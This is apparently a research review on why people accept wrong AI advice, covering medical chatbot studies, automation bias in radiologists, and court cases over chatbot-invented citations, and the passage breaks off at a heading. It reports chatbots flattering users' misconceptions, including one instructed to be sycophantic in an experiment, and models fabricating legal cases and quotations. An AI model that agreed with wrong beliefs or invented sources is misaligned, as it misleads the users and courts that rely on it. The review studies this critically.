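The drop from 94.9% to about 69% may partly reflect a difference in the questions asked, as well as users' poor descriptions. The researchers asked the models directly which conditions were relevant, whereas a user might ask only whether to see a doctor. A sensible reply to that question may not name any condition, yet it would add to the drop.

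Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient, instructing it to act like someone without medical knowledge and consult the same three chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with under 34.5% for people. The chatbots and scenarios were the same, so the difference must come from the users. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of what users typed from the effect of how they interpreted the replies. GPT-4o's medical knowledge could have helped with both, even though it was playing a patient who had none.

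Tests with simulated patients also failed to predict which scenarios people would find difficult. The simulated patients' success rates at naming conditions were unrelated to those of the human users. Scores on medical exam questions were little better as predictors. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the matching scenario right. A developer who relied on either test could easily conclude that a chatbot was ready for the public when it wasn't.

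### Invented patients and old models

Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford University network that evaluates medical AI, told the newspaper that people might ask about their own health differently from the way they ask about an invented scenario. Patients might do better than the participants, who knew only what was in the scenario, because patients can feel where it hurts and can answer any follow-up question. But they might also do worse, because they have to describe their symptoms themselves, while the participants started from a clear description written by doctors.

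*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's experience and a well-described case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by interviewing the patient. In a 1975 study cited in the paper, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the interview matched their final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. People also give incomplete descriptions outside role-playing experiments. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) found missing context and leading questions in a collection of 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots.

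The models are also old, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024. A spokesperson for OpenAI told the newspaper that it had retired the model tested and that its current models were significantly better at answering health questions. According to OpenAI's own data, the current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions should help with missing information, but they would do less for users who receive the right suggestion and don't use it. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether people using them will do better.

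Some of the old problems remain in newer models tested without users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers most often, but all three models sometimes understated the urgency, particularly in acute cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. How often they appeared to misjudge urgency depended partly on whether the case came as an exam question or as a message from a patient.

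Experiments in which patients use newer models are harder to find. A 2025 review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, covered four studies of how well language models judge urgency, but patients did not enter their own symptoms in any of them. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology completed a much larger trial in July 2025, according to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), but the entry lists no results. They planned to have 6,360 people in China diagnose written cases with the help of either the Chinese language model DeepSeek or a search engine. Participants had to write down a first guess before using either tool, which may have made them less willing to accept a chatbot's suggestion.

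### Novices and a flattering chatbot

In the medical experiment, the clearest fault in users' messages was missing information. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) instead studied users who had a wrong idea and a chatbot that agreed with it. The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each tried to fix two short programs that learn to make predictions from data, one about people's incomes and the other about the quality of wines. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. One was that a group in the income data outnumbered the other by ten to one, which can lead a program to neglect the smaller group.

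The students used a high-sycophancy chatbot for one program and a low-sycophancy chatbot for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Nobody told them that the chatbots differed. Both ran on GPT-4.1, and both received a list of the student's misconceptions from a separate program that had seen the solutions. Only the high-sycophancy chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic, and the other tended to correct the student.

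The researchers therefore engineered the sycophancy, and they gave the low-sycophancy chatbot help that ordinary chatbots don't get. Ordinary chatbots probably fall between the two, but some commercial versions have been very agreeable. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

Bo and colleagues scored each repaired program on a scale from 0% (predicted no better than the broken version) to 100% (predicted as well as a version with all four errors fixed). Students averaged 49.3% with the low-sycophancy chatbot and 4.8% with the high-sycophancy one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely, and some students made the program worse. But every student used both chatbots, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003).

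The students voiced misconceptions about equally often with both chatbots and were about equally willing to rely on either. But they spent roughly 47% of their time overrelying on the high-sycophancy chatbot and 3% overrelying on the other. One student spent several exchanges trying to fix irrelevant code and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

Part of the gap in overreliance follows from how the researchers defined overreliance. They counted a stretch of work only if the student voiced a misconception, the chatbot confirmed it and the student acted on it. They had also told the high-sycophancy chatbot to confirm misconceptions. One of the two people who classified the work had designed the chatbots and run the sessions. The prediction scores are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's judgment.

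Before and after each task, the students rated 12 statements about the program on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their wrong beliefs moved toward the truth when they used the low-sycophancy chatbot but barely changed when they used the high-sycophancy one. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but the wrong beliefs did not become significantly firmer, so this result shows only a failure to correct them. Nobody worked without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether students using the high-sycophancy chatbot did worse than they would have alone.

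The effect on beliefs was smaller among students who used chatbots often, although 24 people are too few to be sure of that. The low-sycophancy chatbot's corrections didn't always work. One student believed that the income program could not be "overfitting" (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere) because the data had only six features. The chatbot explained that the program was overfitting, but the student ignored this and rated the chatbot as less reliable for saying so.

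Only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy. Of the other 17 (71%), 12 had noticed no difference and five mentioned something else, such as formatting or tone. On average, the students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They did sense some of the effect, because they rated the low-sycophancy chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and thought their programs had improved more with it. But many attributed the difference to their own questions, which gave them less reason to doubt the chatbot's answers. One student thought the work with the flattering chatbot had gone badly because the student's questions were uninformed.

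In pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved much alike when students asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, because these revealed little of what the students believed. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore had students write down their ideas first and encouraged them to start from those, which probably made the effect larger. The pilot sessions also suggest that asking open questions is a simple precaution. If the accountant asks how to preserve green beans, the chatbot has no mistaken belief to agree with, but asking how long to boil them assumes that boiling is the right method.

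### Guessing a rule from three numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested an ordinary chatbot and others with special instructions, using a puzzle adapted from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Their 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as numbers that go up by two.

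The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its sequences:

| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen freely, with enthusiastic praise | 11.8% | not given |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen freely (default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

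People using the default chatbot became slightly more confident, even though 94% ended with a wrong answer. Those who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, and their confidence fell steeply. A sequence such as 14-2-8 rules out "goes up by two", so even those who never found the rule had good reason to doubt their guess.

The instructed chatbots had to show only sequences that fit the real rule. They could still mislead people by choosing which true examples to show, as the fact-selecting bot can in Chandra and colleagues' four-step model.

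The evidence about confidence is stronger than the evidence about discovery. Before collecting data, Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find the rule less often with confirming sequences than with contradicting ones. The rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The corresponding difference in confidence, +9.5 against −20.6, was clear. The comparison between the default chatbot and random sequences was exploratory (not among their predictions), but the gaps are too large to attribute to chance.

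More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group with confirming sequences. Some may have given up after seeing their guesses fail. But even if everyone missing from the random group had kept their original confidence, the average change would still have been about −48, so dropout can't account for the contrast with the default chatbot.

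Batista and Griffiths call the default chatbot's effects indistinguishable from those of the chatbot that confirmed guesses. Their test treated discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points. Both groups' rates were below that margin, so the test provides little evidence about discovery.

The default chatbot also may not have been responding to people's guesses. After 2-4-6, the sequence 8-10-12 is an obvious choice, and a chatbot might show it whatever the user had guessed. The user and the chatbot would then be overlooking the same possibilities independently, and the apparent amplification would partly be coincidence. Comparing the sequences it showed to people with different guesses would help to test this, but the published analysis compares only discovery and confidence. Batista and Griffiths suggest, among other possible explanations, that models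 tend to produce examples consistent with the conversation so far, and that preference training has taught them to agree.

### Opinions and quarrels

The number puzzle is abstract, and people have little stake in the answer. Batista and Griffiths describe two sets of experiments from 2025 on more everyday subjects. Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that participants rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. Cheng and colleagues studied users' conflicts with other people and found that a sycophantic chatbot left users more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make peace.

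Rathje and colleagues' participants rated the flattering chatbot's replies as better and were more willing to use it again, and Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and considered it less biased. Bo and colleagues' students, by contrast, rated their two chatbots about equally. The students could see from the scores whether their programs were improving, whereas someone told they are right about a quarrel gets no such feedback.

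These experiments show that agreement can make people more certain about things they care about. But researchers couldn't mark answers to most of the questions as right or wrong, so they can't compare the added certainty with accuracy.

### Which links the experiments establish

Bean and colleagues provide the most realistic evidence that a user's input can make a model's answer worse. Incomplete messages were associated with worse answers, but the study didn't establish that they were the cause, because it didn't randomly assign some users to leave out a symptom. The number puzzle comes closer to a controlled test because the fixed list kept people's guesses from affecting the sequences they saw, and those people did much better. But the default chatbot may have chosen its sequences without regard to the guess. The strongest evidence that user input can worsen answers still comes from tests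 of models alone, in which the model changed its position after researchers repeated a false claim or objected to a right answer.

Bo and colleagues built the link from user to model into their high-sycophancy chatbot, so their experiment can't show how strong that link is in ordinary chatbots. It does show how harmful the link can be, since students who were told their misconceptions were right acted on them and made no measurable progress. This is related to the link from model confidence to user acceptance, but here the chatbot's agreement, rather than a sure tone, led students to accept what it said. None of the three main experiments varied how sure the chatbot sounded.

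Batista and Griffiths give the best evidence that users can become more certain over a conversation without getting closer to the truth. The increase in certainty with the default chatbot was small, and three rounds are too few to show whether it would continue as the formal models predict. Bo and colleagues found that wrong beliefs did not strengthen significantly over sessions of 10 to 15 minutes.

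All three experiments tested people who were not experts in the task, so they can't show how much knowing the subject would have helped a doctor given the headache scenario or an experienced programmer using the flattering chatbot.

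## Comparisons of novices and experts using the same AI advice

If people accept wrong answers because they lack knowledge, those who know a subject should catch more of them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, though the researchers had only simulated one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

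| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misjudged over half of those images. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings, according to the AuntMinnie trade-press report *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

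Nobody in this experiment read the images without suggestions, so some of the gap could be due to those 12 images being harder for novices. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the readers were responding to an imaginary product.

### The same scans with and without the software

A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), includes the missing comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each reader saw every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial software that marks suspected aneurysms and once without. Half of the scans had at least one false mark. The table shows how often readers were certain that a falsely marked spot was harmless.

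| Readers (three in each group) | Without the software | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in their first year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

On their own, the residents judged these spots as well as the specialists did, but they then gave up many of their correct judgments when the software's results differed. The scans were identical both times, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the change. This is good evidence of amplification from system to user. With the software, the residents also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false findings, compared with 9 without it.

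The residents also gained more from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and 100% with it, while the neuroradiologists went from 94% to 97%. The groups were tiny, and false marks were far more common than a reader might see on an ordinary day. But the residents' large gain and large loss probably both came from deferring to the software.

### How much novices gain

Advice that is usually right can help novices the most. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 doctors at a Seoul hospital to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. The doctors worked first alone and then, three months later, with an AI system that got the main diagnosis right 95% of the time.

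| | Right alone | Right with AI | Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their first | Right when they rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% | 42.3% |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% | 46.7% |
| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% | 16.7% |

The professors did much better than the senior residents before seeing the AI's advice, but worse afterward. They overruled the AI about twice as often as the senior residents did, and were right in only 11 of those 26 cases. They were still much better at judging when to overrule it than the junior residents, who were right in only 8 of 48 cases.

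Everyone read the photographs alone first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Some of the changes were also due to inconsistency, since in 33 cases a doctor whose first diagnosis matched the AI's correct one gave a wrong diagnosis the second time. The researchers used only photographs on which two specialists agreed, which probably removed the hardest cases, where a professor's knowledge might have helped more.

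Language models have produced similar gains. In *Bridging the experience gap*, junior anesthesiologists averaged 70.7 for decision safety when working alone and 90.3 with the model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 94.3 for senior colleagues. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, non-specialists went from making 60.0% of stroke-treatment decisions correctly to 84.6%. Expert specialists did not improve significantly, probably because they had little room to do so. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that the differences between four experience levels disappeared once 28 physicians had seen a model's suggested diagnoses, though the study covered only five cases.

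*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), the largest study, found no such pattern. In it, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without AI. The effect of AI on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4. Neither years of experience, specialization in the chest, experience with AI tools nor accuracy without AI predicted who would benefit.

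Yu and colleagues also showed how such a pattern can appear by chance. A radiologist who has an unlucky first attempt at a case will probably do better on a second attempt, and if the second attempt is made with AI, the AI will seem to have helped. After a lucky first attempt, the AI will seem to have made the radiologist worse. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more when the researchers measured unaided skill and benefit from AI on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements.

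That problem could affect *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, which reports that among 185 medical students, those who scored lowest without AI gained the most from it. It matters less when researchers group people by rank, as Yi and colleagues did, because a doctor's rank doesn't depend on luck in a single test. But all 140 of their participants were radiologists, so the results can't show what happens to someone who has never read an X-ray.

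Reviews of medical imaging have not settled whether less experienced readers gain more from AI assistance than experts do. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* examined 13 studies that reported results by experience. Several found larger gains for less experienced readers, but many had only one reader at a given level. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung-nodule detection, reports gains of 17.4 percentage points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It cautions against treating this as a real difference, because the senior figure comes from a single study and researchers define "junior" in different ways.

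### Experienced radiologists and GPT-4

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. They diagnosed 20 published cases in four groups, three of which saw output from GPT-4. One saw a single diagnosis, another a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and the third a ranked list of five diagnoses.

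When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw only that diagnosis, with or without the reasoning, gave the same wrong answer in roughly 25% to 31% of cases. Those who saw a list of diagnoses repeated its wrong first entry in 63% to 80% of cases. When GPT-4 was right, radiologists agreed with it in 75% to 94% of cases. The advice affected accuracy in much the same way for radiologists with more than 12 years of experience and those with less, so the form of the advice seems to have mattered more than additional experience.

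Those groups compare experts with other experts, and the study doesn't report accuracy by experience separately for right and wrong advice. Some of the radiologists would also have reached the wrong diagnosis without help. Still, about 30% is far lower than the 73% of wrong answers that chatbot users accepted in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. The gap is in the expected direction, but the tasks differ too much to attribute all of it to expertise.

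### Tutors who knew no more than the public

Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 members of the public. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" fails. Everyone first completed a short training module, and GPT-4 then provided verdicts. The researchers arranged for 80% of these verdicts to be right.

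The tutors were not experts at this task. Without AI, they judged 69.6% of the responses correctly, compared with 71.4% for the public, which is not a significant difference. But wrong AI advice misled the tutors less. On items where the AI was wrong, their error rate was 51.6% without a verdict and 66.0% with a plain verdict on screen, an increase of about 14 points. The public's error rate on these items increased by about 22 points, from 53.6% to 75.5%.

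The tutors also resisted good advice. The published accuracy figures imply that they got about 21% of the items wrong when the AI was right, compared with 13% for the public. The AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the tutors lost more correct answers by resisting good advice than they gained by resisting bad advice. Across all conditions, they were right 71.2% of the time and the public 74.7%.

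A professional title evidently doesn't guarantee knowledge of the question at hand. The tutors' training may have made them trust themselves more, although Chen and colleagues did not measure that.

### When a person adds to the system's accuracy

Whether a person improves on the AI's accuracy depends on the share of its wrong answers they correct (*d*) and the share of its right answers they change to wrong ones (*r*). The equation that Strigini and colleagues used for breast-cancer screening implies that the person adds accuracy only when the AI is right less than *d* ÷ (*d* + *r*) of the time.

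Applying this to the two experiments with enough detail gives:

| | Spoiled right advice (r) | Corrected wrong advice (d) | Person adds accuracy only if the system is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20.3% | 19.8% | 49% of the time |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 18.7% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 17.7% | 45.5% | 72% |
| Tutors | 21% | 34% | 62% |
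| Members of the public | 13% | 24.5% | 65% |

The suggestions in the mammography experiment were right 70% of the time after the first ten. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly, at 71.3%. The inexperienced ones were right 61.7% of the time. If the system had been right 90% of the time and the radiologists had treated its advice in the same way, even the very experienced group would have been less accurate than the system, at about 79%.

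A person can therefore gain from an AI system and still make its output worse. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a trial with 50 physicians, access to a language model helped little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone also beat every group of radiologists.

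Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* gives one explanation from Alex Moehring, an economist who also worked on the study by Yu and colleagues. In his research, radiologists with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, even though the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. The radiologists responded to the tool but gave it too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also counted evidence twice. If a radiologist and the AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow, their agreement provides less confirmation than two independent signs would.

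Overall accuracy isn't always the right goal, however, because it treats every mistake as equally serious. The readers in the aneurysm experiment agreed that missing a real aneurysm is much worse than raising a false alarm. A model tested on its own can also score misleadingly well because somebody else has prepared the case, as in the experiment by Bean and colleagues.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

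The thresholds above assume that people keep checking in the same way as the system improves, but they may not. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each. Collins (2024) notes in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, that the recruiters assessed applicants' mathematical ability and that the data came from an international test of adult skills.

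Recruiters were randomly assigned an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters with the 75% system outperformed those with the 85% system. The 75% group spent longer on each application and was less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Big Think adds that this group got better at working with the AI over time, while recruiters with the better AI did not.

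In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, people put in less effort as the system improves because checking is less likely to change the outcome. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 15% leaves the number of uncaught errors unchanged if users accept wrong answers 1.67 times as often as before. A recruiter who accepts half of the weaker system's errors would have to accept more than 83% of the better system's errors for the total to rise.

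Inattention can explain only so much, though. If recruiters and AI are scored in the same way, a recruiter who approved every recommendation would be right about 85% of the time with the 85% system and about 99% of the time with the 99% system. So either the recruiters with the weaker system were right more than 85% of the time, or those with the better system were also overruling it when it was right.

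All 181 participants were professionals, so the experiment doesn't compare experts with novices. It does show that a qualified person's detection rate can vary. In the Wharton discussion, the economist Gérard Cachon makes the related point that as a system gets better, an employer has to pay more to get anyone to inspect its work carefully.

### Knowing about AI

Many proposals for protecting users rely on their knowledge of AI, which is easy to confuse with knowledge of the subject. There is little evidence that knowing about AI protects them. In the study by Yu and colleagues, radiologists who had used AI tools before did not benefit more or less than the others.

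*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's average diagnostic reasoning score was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations.

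After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those cases. Their course on AI did not fully protect them, though it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference doesn't show whether physicians did worse with AI than they would have alone. It did not report results by clinical experience.

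KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement, credits an AI-literacy course with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points in an earlier trial. This appears to be the trial that Akhtar (2025) registered as *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*. According to the registration, every participating doctor would complete at least ten hours of training, and the trial would compare those with ChatGPT-4o to those without it. If it is the same trial, the 27.5 points measure how much the chatbot helped trained doctors and don't show what the training added.

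More favorable evidence comes from a survey, *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, in which students who said they understood AI better also said they checked its answers more often. Both measures are self-reported, and conscientious students may be more likely both to learn about AI and to check its answers. Checking also takes some knowledge of the subject. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

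Knowing that chatbots make mistakes is a reason to doubt all of their answers, whereas someone who knows the subject can tell which ones to doubt. When Li and colleagues warned people that an AI was overconfident, for example, those people also rejected more of its right answers. Very experienced mammogram readers corrected more than twice as many of an AI's wrong suggestions as inexperienced readers did, and replaced slightly fewer of its right ones with wrong answers.

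### Knowing one's own limits

Differences in how well people judge their own ability may also explain part of what looks like an effect of expertise. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that experts reject good advice too often and novices accept bad advice too readily. The paper defines an "expert" as anyone who considers their own expertise high, whatever their credentials. The tutors fit that definition better than the usual one.

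AI can make it harder for people to judge how well they are doing. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with access to wrong answers became far more confident as their accuracy fell. Experienced professionals can also misjudge how much AI helps them. The radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues found all three forms of GPT-4 output about equally helpful, although those who saw step-by-step reasoning were nearly ten percentage points more accurate than those who saw the list. Each radiologist saw only one form, so they couldn't compare them.

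*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* similarly concludes that medical students couldn't reliably tell helpful AI influence from harmful influence. AI made 65 of the 185 students more accurate and 26 less accurate, and both groups rated it as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed. But the students were rating how much the AI influenced them, and it had influenced both groups, so their ratings were accurate on that question. Asking whether the AI had helped would have been a better test.

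A realistic view of one's own ability doesn't necessarily protect a person from wrong advice. The inexperienced mammogram readers were rightly less confident in their ratings, yet wrong suggestions misled them most. Someone who knows that they can't read an X-ray, or can't tell a safe canning time from a dangerous one, has a good reason to defer to a system that seems reliable. Deferring helps them when the system is right but leaves them unprotected from its mistakes.

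## Court records, case reports and usage data

Researchers running an experiment know which answers are wrong, but elsewhere a wrong answer usually comes to light only if someone has a reason to check it. Courts are one of the few places where someone does, because a person who cites an earlier case to a judge has an opponent who gains from finding fault with it. If the case does not exist, the judge may explain in a public decision how it came to be cited.

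Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation. Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and reports that it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US cases (59%), and 587 involve lawyers. Law360 Canada reports that people without lawyers submitted the fictitious cases in 87 of 111 Canadian decisions (78%).

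US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. The count can rise because more people use chatbots to write filings, fewer users check the output, or judges and opponents become more alert, so chatbots may not be inventing cases any more often than before.

### Why invented citations get through

Legal citations follow a fixed format, so a language model can easily produce one that looks right. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin told the news agency AFP that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to check it. An expert who reads a citation without checking it has little advantage over a novice.

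Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors by LawDistrict. They fall into three main types, which take different amounts of knowledge to catch:

| Error | Share | What a reader must do to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | 53% | Look it up |
| The case exists, but the filing misdescribes it | 26% | Read the decision and understand it |
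| The quotation isn't in the decision | 20% | Search the decision for the words |

Users without legal training can catch most of these errors if they know that a chatbot can invent cases and know where to look cases up. The accountant with the green beans was worse off, having no reason to suspect the boiling time. Legal training matters most when the chatbot misdescribes a real case, because someone without it can read the decision and still not see that it supports the other side.

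Some failures don't enter the database. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge describes a document, probably from a chatbot, that cited the law accurately, but none of the law it cited was relevant to the case.

The US case *Newbern v. Desoto County School District* (2025) may be an example of a user's needs shaping what an AI system invents. A woman without a lawyer had to show that an officer had violated clearly established law. The court became suspicious because her invented cases fit that argument unusually well compared with her other citations. A model that invents whatever case the user seems to need would produce this pattern. But nobody in the case admitted to using AI, and Charlotin infers its use from the structure and detail of the fake cases.

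Paying for a specialized tool reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Some legal research products retrieve real documents before they answer, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products.

### One citation, from query to court order

In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah appeal from May 2025, an invented case got past both a law clerk and the lawyers at the clerk's firm. According to Charlotin's entry, the clerk, who was unlicensed, put a query to ChatGPT, and the answer included a nonexistent case called *Royer v. Nelson*. The clerk used it in a petition, which the lawyers filed without reviewing its contents. They later said they hadn't known about the AI, and the firm had no policy on using it.

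The opposing lawyers caught the error and showed the court that *Royer v. Nelson* appeared in no official database. The court ordered the petitioner's lawyers to explain themselves, and they quickly admitted fault. The court penalized them and warned that judges in Utah can't look up every case themselves, so they rely on lawyers to do it.

This was a joint failure, since the error reached the petition only because ChatGPT invented material and the firm didn't look it up. The entry doesn't give the wording of the clerk's question, so it's impossible to tell whether the question made the invention more likely. The lawyers were not under-qualified, as they had the training to check the petition but didn't use it.

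Noticing an error doesn't always lead to a proper check. The Straits Times describes a 2026 Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotes in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotes that were invented or misrepresented.

People without lawyers have no clerk or colleague to check their filings, but some know that AI can make errors. In *Ehrlich v. Israel National Academy of Sciences* (2025), a man representing himself asked a court to let him speak at a conference on AI, including its dangers. He disclosed that he had used AI to write his request and asked the court to treat any "technical" error as a good-faith mistake. But he hadn't verified the citations, and the request cited many judgments that didn't exist.

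### What the court counts leave out

A count of failures has to be compared with a total to give a failure rate. Thubron, in *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*, reports on a working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy that covers more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving people without lawyers rose from a long-term average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

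People without lawyers are much more common among the US entries in Charlotin's database (59%) than in federal civil litigation. Their lack of legal knowledge is one possible reason. But they may also use chatbots more than lawyers do, and the database includes state courts, where the mix of litigants may differ.

Shah and Levy also examined 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026 and flagged more than 18% of those from 2026 as likely to contain AI-generated text. This gives some idea of how common chatbot use has become, although AI-generated text can be misidentified. It isn't an error rate, because text from a chatbot can be accurate.

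The database also omits invented citations that the judge, the opponent and the person who filed them all missed, because, as Law360 Canada points out, these leave no trace in the decisions. It therefore gives a minimum count of failures, but little indication of how often AI-assisted filings go wrong.

The people in these records also have reasons to give misleading accounts. Someone caught with a false citation may prefer to blame AI rather than look dishonest, while others have a reason to hide that they used it. In a British case, a former solicitor denied using AI and told the court he had found his cases through Google searches. The regulator could not locate at least 27 of them, and he eventually admitted that he had never read the judgments. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern. In 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, the tool is listed only as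 "implied" or "unidentified", so most of these entries don't show which model failed or what its user asked.

A record occasionally allows a rough comparison of the same person with and without a chatbot. Thubron describes Donald Sauve, a Minnesota man who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a judge with a handwritten complaint. The court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later, with help from ChatGPT and Claude, he submitted a neatly typed complaint and 50 additional filings, and lost again. The bad idea was his own, since he had already sued once before using the chatbots. The chatbots may have made him more confident in it, but the filings prove only that they made it easier to pursue.

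### Bromide in place of table salt

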